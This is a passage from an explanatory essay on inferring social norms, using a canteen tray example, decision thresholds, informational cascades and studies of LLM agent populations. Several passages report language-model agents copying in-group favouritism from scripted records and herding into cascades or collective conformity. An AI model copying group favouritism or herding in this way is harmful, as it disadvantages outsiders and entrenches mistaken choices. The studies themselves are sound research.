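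*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) separated two of these questions in a simulation. Twelve language-model agents, in groups of four, repeatedly decided how many of their 10 points to put into a shared pot. After each round, every agent privately reported which contribution it considered typical and which it considered acceptable. Over 20 rounds, the reports became more similar on both questions, but they still differed more about what was acceptable. Someone who watched only the contributions would have overestimated how settled the standard was.

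### How probable a norm has to be

To choose an action, the newcomer has to compare costs. Let p be the probability that a norm requires diners to return their trays, and c the cost of the walk to the rack. Let L be the loss from breaking the norm if it is real, including any rebuke and the trouble caused to others. Returning the tray costs c for certain, while leaving it costs pL on average. Returning is therefore better when

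p > c/L

A road manager can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a road that may ice over. *Predictability and economic value* traces this model of weather-related decisions to 1922.

If breaking the norm is 10 times as bad as the walk, the threshold is a 0.1 probability that the norm exists. A newcomer who thinks there is probably no norm should still return her tray, unless she is more than 90% sure there isn't one.

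With a threshold this low, she often doesn't need to settle which analysis is right. Suppose she can't choose between two readings of the canteen. In the first, people would mostly comply with any norm and one irritable regular gave all the rebukes, so a norm is almost impossible. In the second, compliance is moderate and the rebukes were independent, so a norm is almost certain. If she thinks the two are equally likely, p is about 0.5, five times the threshold. The majority rule's result doesn't change her decision either. It would count against returning a tray only if returning one were an offence, and none of the 64 returned trays drew a rebuke.

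How probable a norm should be before an agent complies with it depends on the stakes of that norm. The orchard agents that complied only with norms they thought at least 95% probable acted as if breaking a norm were only slightly worse than keeping it.

### When it is worth asking

The newcomer could also ask someone. If p is 0.3 and she doesn't ask, she should return the tray, for a loss of 1. If a fully reliable informant tells her whether the norm exists, she returns the tray only if it does, and her expected loss from returning it falls to 0.3. Asking is worthwhile if the loss from the time or embarrassment involved is less than 0.7.

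In general, a reliable answer is worth min(c, pL) − pc. The first term is the expected cost of the better action without the answer, and the second is the expected cost with it. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, uses the same two quantities to value a forecast.

| Probability of the norm | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with a reliable answer | Value of the answer |
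|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An answer helps the newcomer most at the threshold, where she has no idea which action is better, and helps little when she is almost certain either way.

Real informants are less reliable. Suppose they say "yes" 95% of the time if the norm exists and half the time if it doesn't, because "yes" is the polite answer. If the newcomer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the norm exists, a "no" lowers it to 0.04, so she can leave her tray. Asking reduces her expected loss by only about 0.2, to 0.785. If she starts at 0.7, a "no" lowers the probability only to 0.19. She would return the tray whatever she heard, so she has no reason to ask.

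### Imaginary norms and harmful ones

In the canteen, following an imaginary norm costs only a wasted walk. Other mistakes are worse. Some of the chat groups in *SCENE* expect formal address and others informal, so an agent can offend by guessing wrong in either direction. If complying with a norm that doesn't exist adds a cost w, the threshold becomes

p > (c + w) / (L + w)

With c = 1 and L = 10, a w of 5 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, and a w of 20 raises it to 0.7.

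Enforcing a norm needs a separate threshold. Suppose that reminding someone of a real norm does 1 unit of good, while rebuking someone under a norm that doesn't exist does 4 units of harm. The newcomer should then speak up only if p is above 0.8. Between 0.1 and 0.8, she should return her own tray and say nothing about other people's.

The rule also treats each norm separately, which fails when following one norm makes another harder to follow. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* had this problem when they copied every long-winded habit under a 200-word limit.

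A real norm can also harm somebody. Suppose the regulars expect one another not to let the cleaner sit at their tables. Complying does harm h to the cleaner whether or not the norm is real, so the threshold is (c + h)/L. If h is 4, the newcomer should comply only if she is at least 50% sure of the norm. Once h reaches 9, she has no reason to comply even if she is certain of it.

This assumes the newcomer may weigh the cleaner's humiliation against her own embarrassment. If she thinks she may not, she should first rule out norms like this one, then apply the threshold to the rest. Asking the regulars won't settle the question, because they might still endorse the norm however long they reflect on it.

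### Agents that copy the norm they see

A learner that only copies a group's conduct does not consider the harm. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted language-model agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Each agent saw a scripted record of ten rounds in which members of both groups had divided points. It then divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. The table shows how many more points the agent's own side received. Negative figures mean the agent favoured the other side.

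| Model | Record: each group favoured itself | Record: everyone split evenly | Record: own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

All 18 models that Chen tested leaned in the same direction as the recorded sharing. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group much more than favouritism towards its own. The recorded pattern, which Chen calls a norm, was a regularity in the terms used here, because nobody in the record indicated how members ought to share. The models treated it as a guide to action, as they would under the frequency rule.

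In another experiment, two members of an agent's group mistreated it. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored more of the agent's stated attachment to the group than an apology or repayment did.

GPT-6 Astra shows how a learner can produce the evidence it learns from. When its agents interacted freely instead of reading a script, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies and showed almost no favouritism afterwards. Chen attributes this to the agents starting with even splits, which meant that they observed only even splits.

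Even splits could instead be a fixed habit, unaffected by what others do. The free interaction can't rule this out, but the scripts can, because Astra abandoned even splits when the record showed favouritism. Its favouritism was 5.0 when the record included only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it included only its own. So the loop depended on the other agents' choices, and since those agents used the same model, each agent was in effect learning from copies of itself.

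### How a cascade hides what people know

Copying can cause evidence to be lost even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses people who act one after another, each seeing what earlier people did but not what those people knew.

Suppose newcomers join a canteen one after another, and there is a 50% chance that the canteen has a tray norm. Each newcomer has one private hint, such as an overheard remark, which is right 70% of the time. Assume for now that following a nonexistent norm is as bad as breaking a real one, so each newcomer does whatever seems more likely to be right and tosses a coin if it's a tie.

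1. The first newcomer follows her hint. It favours the norm, so she returns her tray.
2. The second can work out the first one's hint from her action. If his own hint agrees, he returns his tray. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he returns it.
3. The third has a hint against the norm. The first return multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, because it may have come from a coin toss. Her own hint multiplies them by 0.43. The result is 1.31, a probability of 57%, so she returns her tray despite her hint.
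4. The fourth knows that the third would have returned her tray whatever her hint was. He learns nothing from her action and is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

From the third newcomer on, nobody's action reveals anything, so a hundred returned trays provide no more evidence than the first two. Even if there is no norm, the newcomers have about a 25% chance of ending up in this cascade. A learner who could count 11 of the private hints would be wrong only 8% of the time.

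A cascade is also easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. If everyone heard one more remark against the norm, and it was as reliable as a private hint, the next newcomer would leave her tray if her own hint was also against the norm.

The problem is worse when complying is a small burden compared with the loss from breaking the norm. With c = 1 and L = 10, even the first newcomer returns her tray whatever her hint, because a hint against the norm lowers its probability only to 0.3, still above the threshold of 0.1. All the others do the same whether or not the norm exists, so although each is right to be cautious, a later learner can infer nothing from their returns. If she took ten of them for ten independent hints, she would put the odds of the norm at nearly 5,000 to 1, when they should still be even. Newcomers' conduct becomes informative again when complying is a greater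 burden. If the first newcomer is late and c is 5 for her, the threshold is 0.5, and she leaves her tray if her hint is against the norm.

### Conventions and committed minorities

In real groups, the learner may also help decide which norm the group adopts. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of typically 24 agents that all ran the same language model. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a letter. Both agents gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, every group settled on one, and with three of the four models this took about 15 rounds.

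Little could be inferred from the winning letter about what agents would choose on their own. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no memory picked each about equally often, yet all 40 groups that used Llama 3.1 70B settled on M.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to change the group's letter.

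| Model | Group size | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means the group abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The figures for language models come from ten runs per setting, and only three for Llama 3 70B, so the finding that a single agent overturned Q is striking but imprecise. A newcomer who returns her tray every day, whatever anyone else does, is also a committed minority of one. If the others start to follow her, she may mistake a habit she started for an existing norm.

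Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may only be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it and knew that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. That could explain why the agents agree, but not why they agree on M. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes a similar point, that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models. Either way, the learner can't infer each member's own preference from the letter they share. Agents also profit from matching, so they could keep to a letter without thinking that anyone ought to use it.

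A group can even settle on something that most of its members lean against. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked which of two opinions they supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

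P = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m runs from −1 (everyone else supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone else supports the first), h is the agent's own leaning, and β is how strongly it responds to both. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1, so each agent leans slightly towards the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. In a group where 90% support the second, it chooses the first only 6% of the time, so the majority persists. A learner who saw only the second group would wrongly conclude that its members' own leaning is towards the second opinion.

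### Keeping track of independent evidence

The learner can guard against these errors by recording what each person had seen before acting. Suppose that diners who decide for themselves return their trays 80% of the time if there is a norm and 50% of the time if there isn't. Each return multiplies the odds that there is a norm by 1.6. Now suppose a diner copies the previous diner 80% of the time and otherwise decides for himself. After seeing a tray returned, he returns his own 96% of the time if there is a norm and 90% of the time if there isn't, so his return multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. It takes about seven such returns to provide as much evidence as one independent return.

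The learner should discount agreement that copying could explain, but give full weight to departures from what others do. If the same diner leaves his tray after seeing one returned, the probabilities are 4% and 10%, so the odds are multiplied by 0.4, as they would be for an independent diner.

The newcomer should likewise give less weight to the behavior of anyone who has been watching her, and more to what people did before she arrived. An AI agent in a group with other agents that use the same model should treat their combined behavior as little more evidence than one agent's, because they are likely to share its habits.

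To choose the size of the discount, the learner must know how strongly people copy one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post, given how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. These measurements predicted how posts spread through whole networks, but measurements that ignored the number of contacts did not. In a canteen, the newcomer could compare what the same diners do alone and in company.

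It also helps to keep some members' choices free of influence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents using 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs. For each model, one population chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations, as a baseline for the 16 populations that could see running totals. For every model, when the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the baseline did.

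In an earlier experiment with people, the popularity of songs moved back towards independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups. The populations of AI agents showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough, since the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics, and a taste in songs isn't a norm. But a learner surrounded by AI agents shouldn't assume that an early mistake will correct itself.

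The analysis by Bikhchandani and colleagues suggests another remedy, which is for people to share their hints as well as their actions. Even someone who follows the crowd then tells others what she knows, and enough contrary hints will eventually change what everyone does. So the newcomer should ask diners what they have heard or seen, and from whom, before asking what they conclude. Three diners who heard about the norm from the same colleague count as one source.

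Asking can change people's behaviour too. In the simulation by Muralidharan and colleagues, agents contributed 0.6 to 1.4 points more (out of 10) when they had to report their expectations each round, perhaps because they saw their earlier answers when they next decided. A diner who has just answered a question about trays may return hers that day for the same reason. The newcomer should note whom she has asked and count their trays separately the next time she counts.
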